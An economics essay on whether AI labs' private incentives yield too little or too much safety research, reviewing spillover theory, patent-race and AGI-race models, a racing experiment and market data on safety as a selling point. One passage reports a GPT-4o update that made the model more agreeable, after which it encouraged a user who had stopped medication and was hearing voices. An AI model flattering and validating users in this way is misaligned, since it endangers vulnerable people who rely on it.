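# Do private incentives produce too little or too much AI safety research?

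## How economists judge whether there is too much or too little research

AI safety research aims to reduce the harm AI systems may do, whether through accidents, deliberate misuse or people losing control of very capable systems. Universities, charities and government institutes do some of it. The companies that develop the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do a good deal of it. These companies, known in the field as labs, also pay for capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more and competes with safety research for staff and computers.

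Laws and voluntary commitments set some minimum, but beyond it each lab decides how much safety research to fund. A company that has to earn money will tend to base that decision on how much the research benefits the company, while the rest of the world may benefit much more than the company does, or less. Economists have studied this gap for research in general since the 1950s, but they have hardly started on AI safety. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal list the balance between the benefits and risks of advanced AI among the questions economists still have to answer. The available tools therefore come from the study of ordinary industrial research, and some fit safety research better than others.

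### Private and social return

The private return on research is the gain to the company that pays for it. For a lab's safety research, that might include sales to customers who want a dependable product, or avoided lawsuits and scandals. The social return is the total gain to everyone, minus any losses to rivals. A company has reason to fund a project if the private return is higher than the cost, and the project is worth doing for society if the social return is higher than the cost. So an industry does too little research when companies turn down projects that are worth doing for society, and too much when they carry out projects that aren't. An industry can do both at once, with different projects.

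One can get from one return to the other by addition and subtraction:

social return = private return − profit taken from rivals + what rivals learn + what customers gain beyond the price + harm that outsiders avoid

A knowledge spillover is the benefit that others get from a company's research without paying for it. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, give the example of computer makers who study a competitor's better chip and improve their own machines. This raises the social return to the research, but it may well lower the private return to the company that made the chip. The leakage rate is the share of a company's research benefit that each rival also gets. It runs from 0 for a perfect secret to 1 for a finding that rivals can use as effectively as its owner can. An intertemporal spillover is one that benefits later researchers who build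 on the work.

Customers gain when a product is worth more to them than they pay for it. Outsiders, who neither buy nor sell the product, gain when research prevents harm to them, such as a fraud that a chatbot would have helped to write. Jones and Summers, who have ordinary products in mind, do not list outsiders' gains separately, but an assessment of safety research needs to include them.

Economists subtract business stealing, the part of a company's gain that is profit lost by its rivals. They count duplication, where several companies pay to discover the same thing, as a cost. If two labs each spend 10 on the same finding, the cost to society is 20.

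Suppose a lab can run a safety project that costs 10 and earns it 12, of which 5 comes from customers who leave a rival. The lab goes ahead. If rivals learn something worth 4 from the result and the public avoids harm worth 3, the project is also worthwhile for society. The 5 is the rival's loss, so society gains 12 − 5 + 4 + 3 = 14, which is more than the cost. Now suppose that rivals learn something worth only 1 and the public gains nothing. The lab's cost and earnings are the same as before, so it still goes ahead, but society gains only 12 − 5 + 1 = 8, which is less than the project's cost of 10.

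Too little research is harder to see, because it consists of projects that never happen. In the earlier example, rivals gain 4 and the public gains 3. If the lab's earnings fall from 12 to 9, with 5 still taken from the rival, the lab drops the project because it costs 10. Society would have gained 11 (9 + 4 + 3 − 5), which is more than the project's cost.

### Why companies may do too little

The argument that markets produce too little research goes back to Richard Nelson's 1959 paper on the economics of basic science and Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow started from the ways information is unusual as a product. It may cost a lot to produce but almost nothing to pass on. Buyers can't judge its value until they see it, and once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay for it. Anyone who buys it can resell it, and employees who change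 jobs take it with them.

Patents only partly help. Arrow imagined tests showing that a metal resists high heat. In principle, the inventor could charge everyone who uses the metal for that reason. But another inventor who hears of the result and starts testing related metals has used the information too, and Arrow thought patent law would have to be impossibly complicated to make all such people pay. He expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, because its results are mostly used in other people's research.

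He had two further reasons. The first is that research is risky, and a company cannot really insure itself against failure because the insurance would weaken its incentive to succeed. The second is that any number of people can use a finding once it exists, so any price above the cost of passing it on shuts out someone who could have used it at almost no extra cost. A company that is better able to charge for its findings therefore has more reason to do research, but each finding gets used less.

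Arrow also worked out when customers receive gains that the inventor cannot collect. Suppose an invention lowers the cost of making a good from 10 to 9 in a competitive industry. The inventor can collect the whole saving by charging manufacturers a royalty of 1 per unit, which leaves the price at 10. If the saving is very large, however, the inventor earns most by setting a royalty that lets the price fall, and buyers keep part of the benefit. Arrow tentatively concluded that markets are biased against major inventions in particular.

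The textbook view is now that markets provide too little innovation. In *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation*, Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams (2019) think this is likely on theoretical grounds and conclude that evidence from the United States and other advanced economies supports it.

Nelson later had reservations about this framing. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he objected to treating universities merely as a remedy for market failure, because scientific communities have their own traditions and ways of working. He also thought that he and Arrow had been too ready to treat research uncertainty as a matter of known odds, when researchers often cannot even imagine the path their work will take. Both points seem to apply to AI safety. If a lab does less safety research than society would want, there is no gap if a university or public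 institute does the same work, and probably no one can put reliable odds on what a safety project will find.

### Why companies may do too much

The opposite argument is based on rivalry between firms. Jones and Summers describe a manufacturer who finds a way to make a machine slightly more cheaply than any competitor. The manufacturer may take over the whole market and earn a fortune, while society gains only the small saving in cost.

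Around 1980 economists began to study such rivalry with models of patent races. In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, $n$ identical firms each put down a sum $x$ at the start. The money buys a success rate $h(x)$, the chance of making the discovery in any short stretch of time, and the firm that gets there first takes the whole prize. Firm $i$'s chance of being the winner is then its share of the combined success rate:

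$$\frac{h(x_i)}{h(x_1) + h(x_2) + \dots + h(x_n)}$$

If two equal firms race to make a discovery, each has a one in two chance of winning. If one spends enough to double its success rate, its chance rises to two in three and its rival's falls to one in three. The first firm counts its whole improvement as a gain, though its rival has lost just as much. Together, the firms gain only an earlier discovery, which may be worth less than the money spent. Loury concluded that each firm spends more than would maximise the firms' joint payoff. He also found that too many firms enter the race, because firms keep entering as long as they expect a profit. Additional firms do bring the discovery forward, even though each firm then spends less.

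The model's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes everything and the losers learn nothing. If labs can read the winner's paper on a new safety technique, they lose little by not finding it first, so they have little reason to race. The model fits better where a lab can keep its technique to itself and use it to win customers.

### The growth of knowledge

The two arguments do not settle which effect is larger, and for that economists need some account of how research turns into knowledge over time. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, built theirs around an equation that, leaving aside an extra factor for new goods that only replace old ones, comes to

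$$\dot{A} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

Here $A$ is existing knowledge, $\dot{A}$ is the new knowledge that researchers add per year, $R$ is research effort and $\delta$ is a constant.

The exponent $\lambda$ reflects how much research is duplicated. If it equals 1, doubling research doubles the new knowledge, but if it is 0.5, doubling research yields only about 41 percent more, because researchers increasingly discover the same things. Jones and Williams (1997) call this "stepping on toes" in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*. A single company does only a small share of all research, so it does not notice this effect and expects twice as many researchers to produce twice as many findings. A $\lambda$ below 1 is therefore a reason to expect too much research.

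The exponent $\phi$ measures intertemporal spillovers. When $\phi$ is above 0, earlier work makes later work more productive, which the same two authors call standing on shoulders. With $\phi$ at 0.5, for example, quadrupling the stock of knowledge doubles what a given research effort yields. The company that did the earlier work earns nothing from this, so a positive $\phi$ is a reason to expect too little research. But $\phi$ can also be negative, if researchers make the easy discoveries first and leave the hard ones for later. Jones and Summers consider it an open question which effect is larger.

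In their 1997 paper Jones and Williams used this equation to give the social return an exact meaning. Imagine that society consumes one unit less today and spends it on research. Tomorrow it does less research than planned, by just enough to bring knowledge back to the path it would have followed anyway, and consumes the proceeds. The social rate of return is the gain in consumption from this manoeuvre. In an economy that grows steadily it equals

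$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\lambda \sigma g_A}{s} + \phi g_A + (g_Y - g_A)$$

where $s$ is the share of output that goes into research, $\sigma$ is the percentage by which output rises when knowledge rises by 1 percent, and $g_A$ and $g_Y$ are the growth rates of knowledge and output. The fraction stands for the extra output that new knowledge makes possible, $\phi g_A$ for the help it gives to later research, and the bracket for the changing cost of producing an idea. If $\tilde{r}$ is higher than the return on ordinary capital, the economy does too little research. Patents, taxes and the number of competitors do not appear in the formula at all. They influence how much research companies choose to do, which is to say $s$. When Jones and Williams put numbers on their 1999 model, they mostly found too little research.

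This formula fits safety research somewhat poorly because $\sigma$ concerns extra output, and growth statistics do not record avoided disasters.

### What labs publish and what they keep

"Safety research" covers several quite different kinds of work. Some researchers develop training methods, such as rewarding a model for answers that human raters prefer. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to find out why it behaves as it does. Others write evaluations, which test for dangerous abilities such as hacking or helping with weapons, or attack a model on purpose to find its weak spots before somebody else does. Engineers build safeguards into products, such as filters that block harmful requests and systems that monitor what an AI agent does on a customer's computer. Safety research also includes investigating why something went wrong.

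Labs differ, but they usually publish methods and evaluation tools, often with code that outsiders can run. They usually keep private their training data, the details of their product safeguards and much of what they learn from incidents.

This matters for the equation because later researchers can build only on the part of $A$ they have access to. Everybody can build on a published method, but if a lab keeps its method secret, a rival with the same problem has to spend money solving it again. Publishing everything may still be a mistake, because a detailed description of a filter helps people who want to get round it as well as other labs. Arrow could assume that wider use of a finding is good, but that assumption fails for some safety findings.

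### Whose gains count

Economists sometimes disagree about whether an industry does too much research because they count different people's gains. Loury judged his racing firms by their joint profit, which leaves out customers. Arrow compared the inventor's reward with the welfare of buyers and sellers, which includes what customers gain from lower prices. For safety research, a third benchmark also includes the welfare of outsiders. A project can be worthwhile by one of these benchmarks but not by another.

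In the earlier example, the lab's project costs 10 and earns 12, of which 5 is taken from a rival. If rivals also learn something worth 2, the labs together gain 9 before costs. That is less than the project costs, so they would cancel it if they could make a binding agreement. If customers get 0.5 more in value than they pay, buyers and sellers together gain 9.5, which is still less than the cost. Counting the 3 of harm that the public avoids brings the total to 12.5, so the project is worth doing by the widest standard.

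The outsiders' share could be far larger than 3. Safety researchers worry partly about shared hazards, meaning disasters that any one lab could cause and that would harm all labs and the public. Labs that maximised their joint profit would take account of the damage to each other but ignore the damage to the public. Outsiders can also lose from safety research if a new method makes a system reliable enough to sell and the lab then releases something riskier than it otherwise would have. Their entry in the sum is then negative, and an amount of research that looks worthwhile to buyers and sellers may be too much for everyone together.

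## The view that labs do too little safety research

People who think labs do too little safety research usually give one of two reasons. The first is that most of the benefit goes to others, so a lab that pays for the research gets back only part of its value. The second is that labs are racing to build the most capable systems, and safety work slows them down. The two reasons often appear together, but either could be true without the other. A lab with no rivals could still ignore the harm it does to the public, and labs whose findings never leaked might still neglect safety because they were racing.

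### Benefits that go to others

Economists call something a public good if nobody can keep others from using it and one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others. A stable climate is the usual example. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the idea to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A company that makes its systems safer pays the whole cost itself, while the benefit spreads across the world. Each company and country therefore has a reason to rely on others' efforts, and if they all do, the total effort falls short of what they would collectively want.

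Safety research produces both knowledge and safety, and others can benefit from either. If a lab keeps a new method secret, the method is what economists call a club good. Like a satellite network, it could serve extra users at almost no cost, but its owner can exclude them. The lab cannot reserve a lower chance of disaster for itself, though, because a secret method that prevents an accident benefits everyone the accident would have harmed. The part of the argument about safety therefore holds even when the leakage rate is zero.

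Suppose there are three labs, and a disaster would cost each of them 100 and the public 1,000. A project that costs 5 would lower the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 1 to each lab, 3 to the three labs combined, and 13 when the public is included. No lab would pay for the project alone, and the three would not pay for it jointly, even though its total benefit is more than twice its cost.

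Blomquist and colleagues claim only that markets "may under-provide" AI safety, by which they mean practices and standards as well as research. They do not estimate the size of the shortfall or argue for a particular policy. They also mention an exception, taken from the economist Mancur Olson, in which one actor has so much at stake that it gains from providing the good alone, whatever others do. Blomquist and colleagues have powerful states in mind, but a very valuable lab might be in the same position. If the disaster in the example would cost one lab 600, that lab would gain 6 from the project and would pay for it.

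The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, also warns that companies have weak incentives to invest in research and other ways of reducing harm. It calls this a typical market failure and gives the example of an AI system that people use to make sexual images of someone without consent. The victim suffers harm that never appears in the developer's accounts. This harm to outsiders is a separate problem from rivals learning from a lab's research.

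In principle, courts could correct this by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Bengio and colleagues doubt that existing liability law can do so, because victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice and because developers, app builders and users all share responsibility. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so it has little reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered a liability of \$20 billion and thought that the large established AI companies could pay it but many of the startups might not. He was surprised to conclude that this inability to pay was not the biggest distortion in the industry.

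Trout puts more weight on the nature of the research. Some safety research improves established techniques, such as training on human ratings, and a lab can use the results in its next product. Other research is exploratory, such as attempts to design AI systems that are safe from the start or to prove mathematically that a system will stay within certain limits. Many experts think such breakthroughs will be necessary as systems become more capable. Exploratory work has large upfront costs that are the same however many customers eventually benefit. Its results are ideas, and economists generally find that ideas leak to other companies more often than physical assets do.

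When competition divides customers among labs, each lab may gain too little from a project to cover its fixed cost. Suppose an exploratory project costs 100 and its result is worth 1 to a lab for every million customers the lab serves. A lab with 150 million customers would gain 150, so it would fund the project. If three labs had 50 million customers each, each would gain only 50 and none would fund it, although the result would be worth 150 to the three together. Leakage makes this worse, because a lab that pays for the project cannot expect to win customers from the others if they copy the result.

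Trout concludes from this that "we should strongly suspect" there is too little exploratory safety research. He infers this from the kind of research it is, and does not measure how much leaks or how much is missing. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in his proposal to require labs to buy insurance, but the reasoning about fixed costs and leakage is standard economics and does not depend on that proposal.

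Trout also thinks labs do too little research only on certain risks. Customers are annoyed by chatbots that invent facts, and banks can't use them for important work, so a lab that solved the problem would gain a large advantage. Competition should produce a good deal of research on frequent, visible failures like this. But preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers, because nobody can tell which lab has done it well. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites press reports that labs rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. He also mentions that OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people.

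Trout's other evidence is a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted society to give safety research more or much more priority. When the question included biased decisions by AI among its examples of safety research, the same proportion wanted more or much more priority, but fewer chose "much more". He infers that experts see the largest gap in research on catastrophic risks, which seems plausible. But people who say a field deserves more priority have not weighed its cost against its benefit, and the question was not about companies in particular. The press reports are also mostly about testing before release, which is only one part of safety research.

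Labs also share a reputation. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry, including operators who had done nothing wrong. The operators came to see that an accident at one plant could hurt them all, and they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Trout expects AI companies to face the same problem. A careless lab would bear only part of the harm from its own accident, and a careful one gets nothing in return for protecting its competitors' reputations. In this case the companies would want more safety for purely commercial reasons if they could agree on it, but the nuclear operators reached such an agreement only after the accident.

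### How a race can mean too much research and too little safety

The argument that racing leads labs to do too little safety research seems odd at first, because firms in Loury's patent race do too much research. One might expect rivalry between labs to produce too much safety research as well.

In theory, racing firms overspend on the research that decides who comes first. If customers and investors reward the lab with the most capable system, that is capability research, and labs may take the extra staff and computers from safety research. Labs could then do too much research in total but too little on safety. If customers instead chose the safest system, the same theory would predict too much safety research.

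The argument also assumes that a lab can't get more of every resource it needs. A lab that can rent more chips and hire more people can speed up without cutting its safety team, but it can't get more time. If it releases a system six months earlier, its safety researchers have six months less to work on it.

Bengio and colleagues write that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor. Trout adds that startups feel this pressure most. Many of them lose money while they grow, and if growth stalls, their investors may leave. To the people who run such a company, falling behind is a danger they face every month, while a catastrophe is rare and may never happen.

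*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model of this in which firms compete to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk that AGI leads to a catastrophe but delays arrival.

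They find that when more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of those resources into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Loury's formula, which may not be the one they use, helps explain why. If one of two equal firms raises its success rate by 10 percent, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 52.4 percent, a relative gain of roughly 5 percent. With five equal firms, the same increase raises its chance from 20 to about 21.6 percent, a relative gain of nearly 8 percent. So a firm with more rivals gains relatively more from being faster.

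The model also has a critical market size, the number of firms above which the risk turns the expected value of reaching AGI from positive to negative. Firms race even when there are more of them than this. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent. The winner can then expect 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100, or −20, so all the firms would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if a rival builds it, a firm can expect −60. As Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

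In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer below the critical size, because firms put some of the extra resources into safety, but more dangerous above that size.

The firms in this model may do too little safety work even by their own standards. Each might prefer a slower and safer race but cannot slow down alone without giving up its chance of winning. Unlike the public-good argument, this one does not depend on counting the public's losses, but it does assume that speed and safety compete for the same resources. If a safety technique also helps to build better products, firms have less reason to drop it.

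### How much of the hurry is due to competition

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to put numbers on the race. His model covers a period in which AI speeds up AI research. It starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, $F$, runs from 0 to 1 over this period. The hazard $\lambda$ is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, provided that it has not happened already:

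$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}$$

The term $h(F)$ is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use. It accumulates for as long as the system exists. The term $k(F)\dot{F}$ is the danger of training a more capable system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it is higher when capability grows faster. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both dangers. It grows according to

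$$\dot{S} = \sigma\, y(s)$$

where $\sigma$ is how much a month of safety research adds to knowledge when it gets its usual 5 percent of a lab's computing power, and $y(s)$ adjusts for a different share $s$. At the usual share $y$ equals 1. Gan sets $\sigma$ at about 0.086, so a year of safety research adds about 1.03 to $S$ and cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36 percent of what it would have been. He assumes that half of this learning needs no computing power of its own. The other half grows with the square root of the share, so that a lab has to spend four times as much computing power to learn one and a half times as fast.

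A slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer at each level, exposed to whatever danger remains. Gan defines the value of a month as the net amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard over the whole period. When labs race at full speed in his main scenario, the extra knowledge adds 10.8 percent to this value and the longer exposure subtracts 2.6 percent, which leaves a little over 8 percent. If all the labs took one month longer, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 percent.

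Delay has a cost for the labs as well. They value money less the later it comes, and Gan puts this at 0.25 percent a month. Labs acting together would accept another month of delay whenever it reduced the total hazard by at least that much. A lab acting alone wants a much larger reduction:

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here $N$ is the number of labs and $r$ is the 0.25 percent, so with three labs, $Nr$ is 0.75 percent. The rate is multiplied by three because a lab that slows down reduces only its own third of the industry's hazard and ignores the benefit to the other two labs. Gan calls this the hazard externality. The rest of the formula describes the contest between labs. $\pi$ is the share of the industry's future value that goes to the winner as a prize, which he sets at one half. $\kappa$ measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds of winning, which he sets at 0.075 a month.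 At that value, a lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning instead of 33 percent. The contest adds 7.5 percentage points, so a lab would slow down only if an extra month were worth about 8.3 percent.

In this scenario, three racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, finish the period in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6 percent. They would use only 0.06 percent of their computing power for capability research at any time, although their total computing power would keep growing.

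The contest's exact share of the difference is hard to determine because each cause strengthens the other. A lab that counts only a third of the relevant hazard gives three times as much weight to every reason to hurry, including the prize. Removing the contest first therefore reduces the risk more than removing it after the hazard externality. Gan calculates the effect in both orders and repeats the calculation for a scenario in which racing carries a 25 percent risk.

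| | Racing carries a 75% risk | Racing carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Part of the gap due to the contest, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Part of the gap due to the contest, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

At the lower risk, the hazard externality accounts for more of the gap, on average, than the contest does. Labs would move too fast even if arriving early did not improve their chance of winning the prize.

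Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and they are not estimates of what real labs will do. He also assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, and chose $\kappa$ to produce that result. So the model shows how decisive the contest would have to be for labs to race this fast, not that they do. If the contest were half as decisive, the labs would take about 29 months and run a 49 percent risk. If it were twice as decisive, they would take under 15 months and run an 81 percent risk.

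No value of $\kappa$ reproduces the assumed race, in which labs choose 50 percent, if the period would take less than about 13 months at full speed or if the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent. Gan mentions surveys in which AI researchers typically put the risk at 5 to 10 percent, though he points out that a period of very rapid progress should be riskier than the future in general. The result also depends on safety research being productive. If labs learned nothing from it, delay would only prolong exposure to the risk, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down.

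Gan's benchmark includes only the labs' own payoffs. Counting the public's losses from a catastrophe would favour an even slower pace, while counting customers' gains from better AI would favour a faster one. He does not work out which effect is larger.

Gan keeps each lab's safety effort fixed at 5 percent of its computing power, which is the model's most important limitation on the question of safety research. He fixed it because the labs in the model earn nothing from serving customers during the period, so if they could choose, they would move their customers' computing power into safety. The model therefore measures how much labs rush, not how much safety research they choose to do, and it cannot show whether 5 percent is too little.

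Labs that hurry still do less safety research before they need it. In the model, safety knowledge grows at the same monthly rate whether labs take 18 months or 69, so labs that take 18 finish with about a quarter as much. One could call that too little safety research, but labs would fix it by slowing down rather than by changing the budget.

Gan also tried making safety research 25 percent more productive. If the labs kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they respond to the lower danger by going faster, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. If real labs do the same, more safety research is still worthwhile, though a little less than it would be if they didn't speed up.

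Like Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Gan finds that more labs make the race worse. To accept a month of delay, a lab needs a 5.0 percent reduction in hazard when there are two labs, 8.3 percent when there are three and 10.6 percent when there are four. In his model, each lab keeps its own computing power when a new one enters, so the result does not describe dividing the same resources among more firms. The result also partly reflects his assumption that an additional lab does not by itself add to the industry's hazard. If every new lab brings its own hazard, each lab may do less capability research as the number of labs grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

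### When rivals can slow down together

The labs in Gan's model choose one pace for the whole period and cannot react if a rival changes its pace. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. They ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government requiring it.

In their model, safety improves at a steady rate that is slower than the firms' top rate of progress. There is no risk as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety has reached. Beyond that level, both firms face a risk of losing their profits for good, and this risk may grow as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety. A firm earns more when its own systems improve and less when its rival's do, but both gain if they improve together.

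The firms can race at full speed or keep pace with safety. If they keep pace, they give up some growth in profits. Pacing together pays at least as well as racing together if

$$\lambda^{\text{eff}} \geq (1-g)(\alpha - \beta)$$

The left side is the effective hazard, which sums up the danger of racing as a single constant rate. On the right side, $\alpha-\beta$ is the growth rate of both firms' profits when both go at full speed, and $g$ is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. If racing makes profits grow by 10 percent a year and safety moves at half speed, pacing reduces the firms' annual profit growth by 5 percentage points. They are better off pacing if the effective hazard is more than 5 percent a year.

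That does not determine what they will do, because one firm might still gain by breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the hazard is low, the firms race and cannot sustain a joint slowdown, or "pacing". At intermediate levels, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. If the hazard is high, only pacing is stable. The firms advance together to the level that safety has reached and then keep pace with it. If one pulls ahead, the other races to catch up, so the lead may not last.

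This contradicts the idea that competing companies must end up racing at full speed. It doesn't directly contradict Gan's numbers, because he assumed that the labs race at the same pace in his more and less dangerous scenarios, and adjusted the strength of the contest to fit. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether the danger itself would make the firms stop. Their answer is more hopeful for two firms that can watch each other closely than it would be for a larger number of labs that keep secrets. They show that pacing becomes harder if a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

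Fudenberg and Koh do not let the firms choose how much safety research to do either, so safety improves at the same rate whatever the firms spend. They find that faster safety progress makes it easier for the firms to slow down together, because the firms have less growth to give up. This suggests another benefit of safety research that a lab would share with its rival. But in a version where the hazard rises in proportion to how far the firms are ahead of safety, racing remains possible even if safety advances at almost full speed.

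### How people behave in a small race

All three models assume that firms calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people play a simple version of such a race for money. They paired participants recruited online. Each person played a company developing a technology and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round.

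A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 point in a round if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had moved furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

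However, winners could lose everything. The chance of this depended on how often the winner had chosen unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent in different versions of the game. In a game of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe would earn 68 each, but with a maximum risk of 90 percent they could expect to keep only about 7. At that risk, both players would do much better if both always chose safe, but either could win the prize with a single unsafe move if the other always chose safe.

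Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people, leaving out the first round. Participants chose unsafe development 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 than at 60 percent, but they did not. Also contrary to the researchers' expectations, people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict unsafe play.

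The clearest other pattern in the data was that people responded to their opponent's choices. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen unsafe in the previous round.

The finding in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is much less secure. It appears after rounds in which both players had chosen safe, when each further step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in the fullest analysis. That result was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.048$), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out how the person had played in the first round ($p = 0.113$). In simpler analyses that did not separate cases by the players' previous choices, people who were behind were if anything slightly less likely to choose unsafe.

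The experiment fits the idea that one competitor's haste encourages another's, but it cannot show that competition causes unsafe behaviour, because there was no comparison group without rivals. The researchers also note that a player's earlier choices influence the opponent's, so the link between the two players' choices is not clear evidence of cause and effect.

The game also differs from the situation of AI labs because the setback hit only the winner who had taken the risk. Labs that take risks with a shared hazard expose others to part of the harm, so they have less reason to hold back than these players had. However, the participants were playing for a few pounds over about twenty minutes, and none of them had to decide how much to spend on research.

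## The view that competition can produce too much safety research

If customers prefer safer AI systems, part of a lab's gain from safety research is business taken from its rivals. Labs competing for customers on safety may together spend more than the research is worth, as firms do in Loury's model of a patent race. They may also duplicate one another's work, because each lab keeps its findings secret to protect its lead.

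On this view, the last part of a lab's safety budget does more to move customers between labs than to prevent harm. This can be true only if customers respond to differences in safety and the harm to people outside the market is fairly small. The view is compatible with thinking that safety research is valuable.

### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that businesses would buy. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but unsafe behaviour can make users trust a lab less. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, and the model then encouraged a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing voices.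 OpenAI withdrew the update within days and admitted that it had damaged trust, as Observer's *As OpenAI and Anthropic Race Toward IPOs, Trust Becomes the Real Product* (2026) recounts.

Customers moved most dramatically in February 2026, when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards for military use, and OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic's Claude then overtook ChatGPT in US app downloads, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that people deleted ChatGPT almost four times as often on the day of the deal as on the day before. But the number of daily US ChatGPT users was soon only 2 percent below the previous week's level. These customers were also reacting to a decision about who may use a model and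 for what, and a lab can turn down a contract without doing any research.

Whether a lab's new customers come from its rivals matters for the argument. Ramp, which handles business spending, tracks which AI companies its clients pay. In January 2026 the share of clients paying Anthropic rose from 16.7 to 19.5 percent, while the share paying OpenAI fell from 36.8 to 35.9 percent. Ramp's economist concluded in *Anthropic's breakout month* that businesses were mostly adding Anthropic and keeping OpenAI. Each company lost about 4 percent of its business customers a month, and 79 percent of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI.

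The evidence for switching grew over the following months. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* reports that OpenAI's share fell by 1.5 percentage points in February, the largest monthly fall Ramp had recorded for any AI company. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 43 percent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI company by May, although 52 percent of businesses that used either Anthropic or OpenAI still used both. A business that keeps both suppliers may still spend less on its original one, so the overlap does not rule out business stealing. The figures don't show how many of these businesses switched because of safety.

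There is some reason to doubt that many did. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) tested whether people who say they value safety are more likely to reward AI answers that contain refusals or disclaimers. The estimates leaned that way, but the difference was not statistically significant. A better test might offer people a choice between a safer product and a cheaper one. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) describes a similar experiment, but its hypothetical plans differed in price, data handling and sponsored content, not in safety.

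Talking about safety can also put customers off. Gioino (2026) writes in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* that airlines learned that raising a fear about their own product was worse than saying nothing. Anthropic told investors in a filing that its safety measures could slow its progress in capability relative to less constrained competitors. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that in the quarter before that filing, Anthropic earned more than 80 percent of its revenue from models less than six months old. That suggests its customers care a good deal about having the latest model.

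### Tsoy's model

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models how competition could lead companies to spend too much on safety. The model has one lab, which rents out its AI system, and several competing companies, called user firms, that build products on it. A user firm might be a travel agency that saves money by letting a chatbot deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it has to pay a fine. Both the lab and the agencies can make such accidents rarer by collecting more data for safety training.

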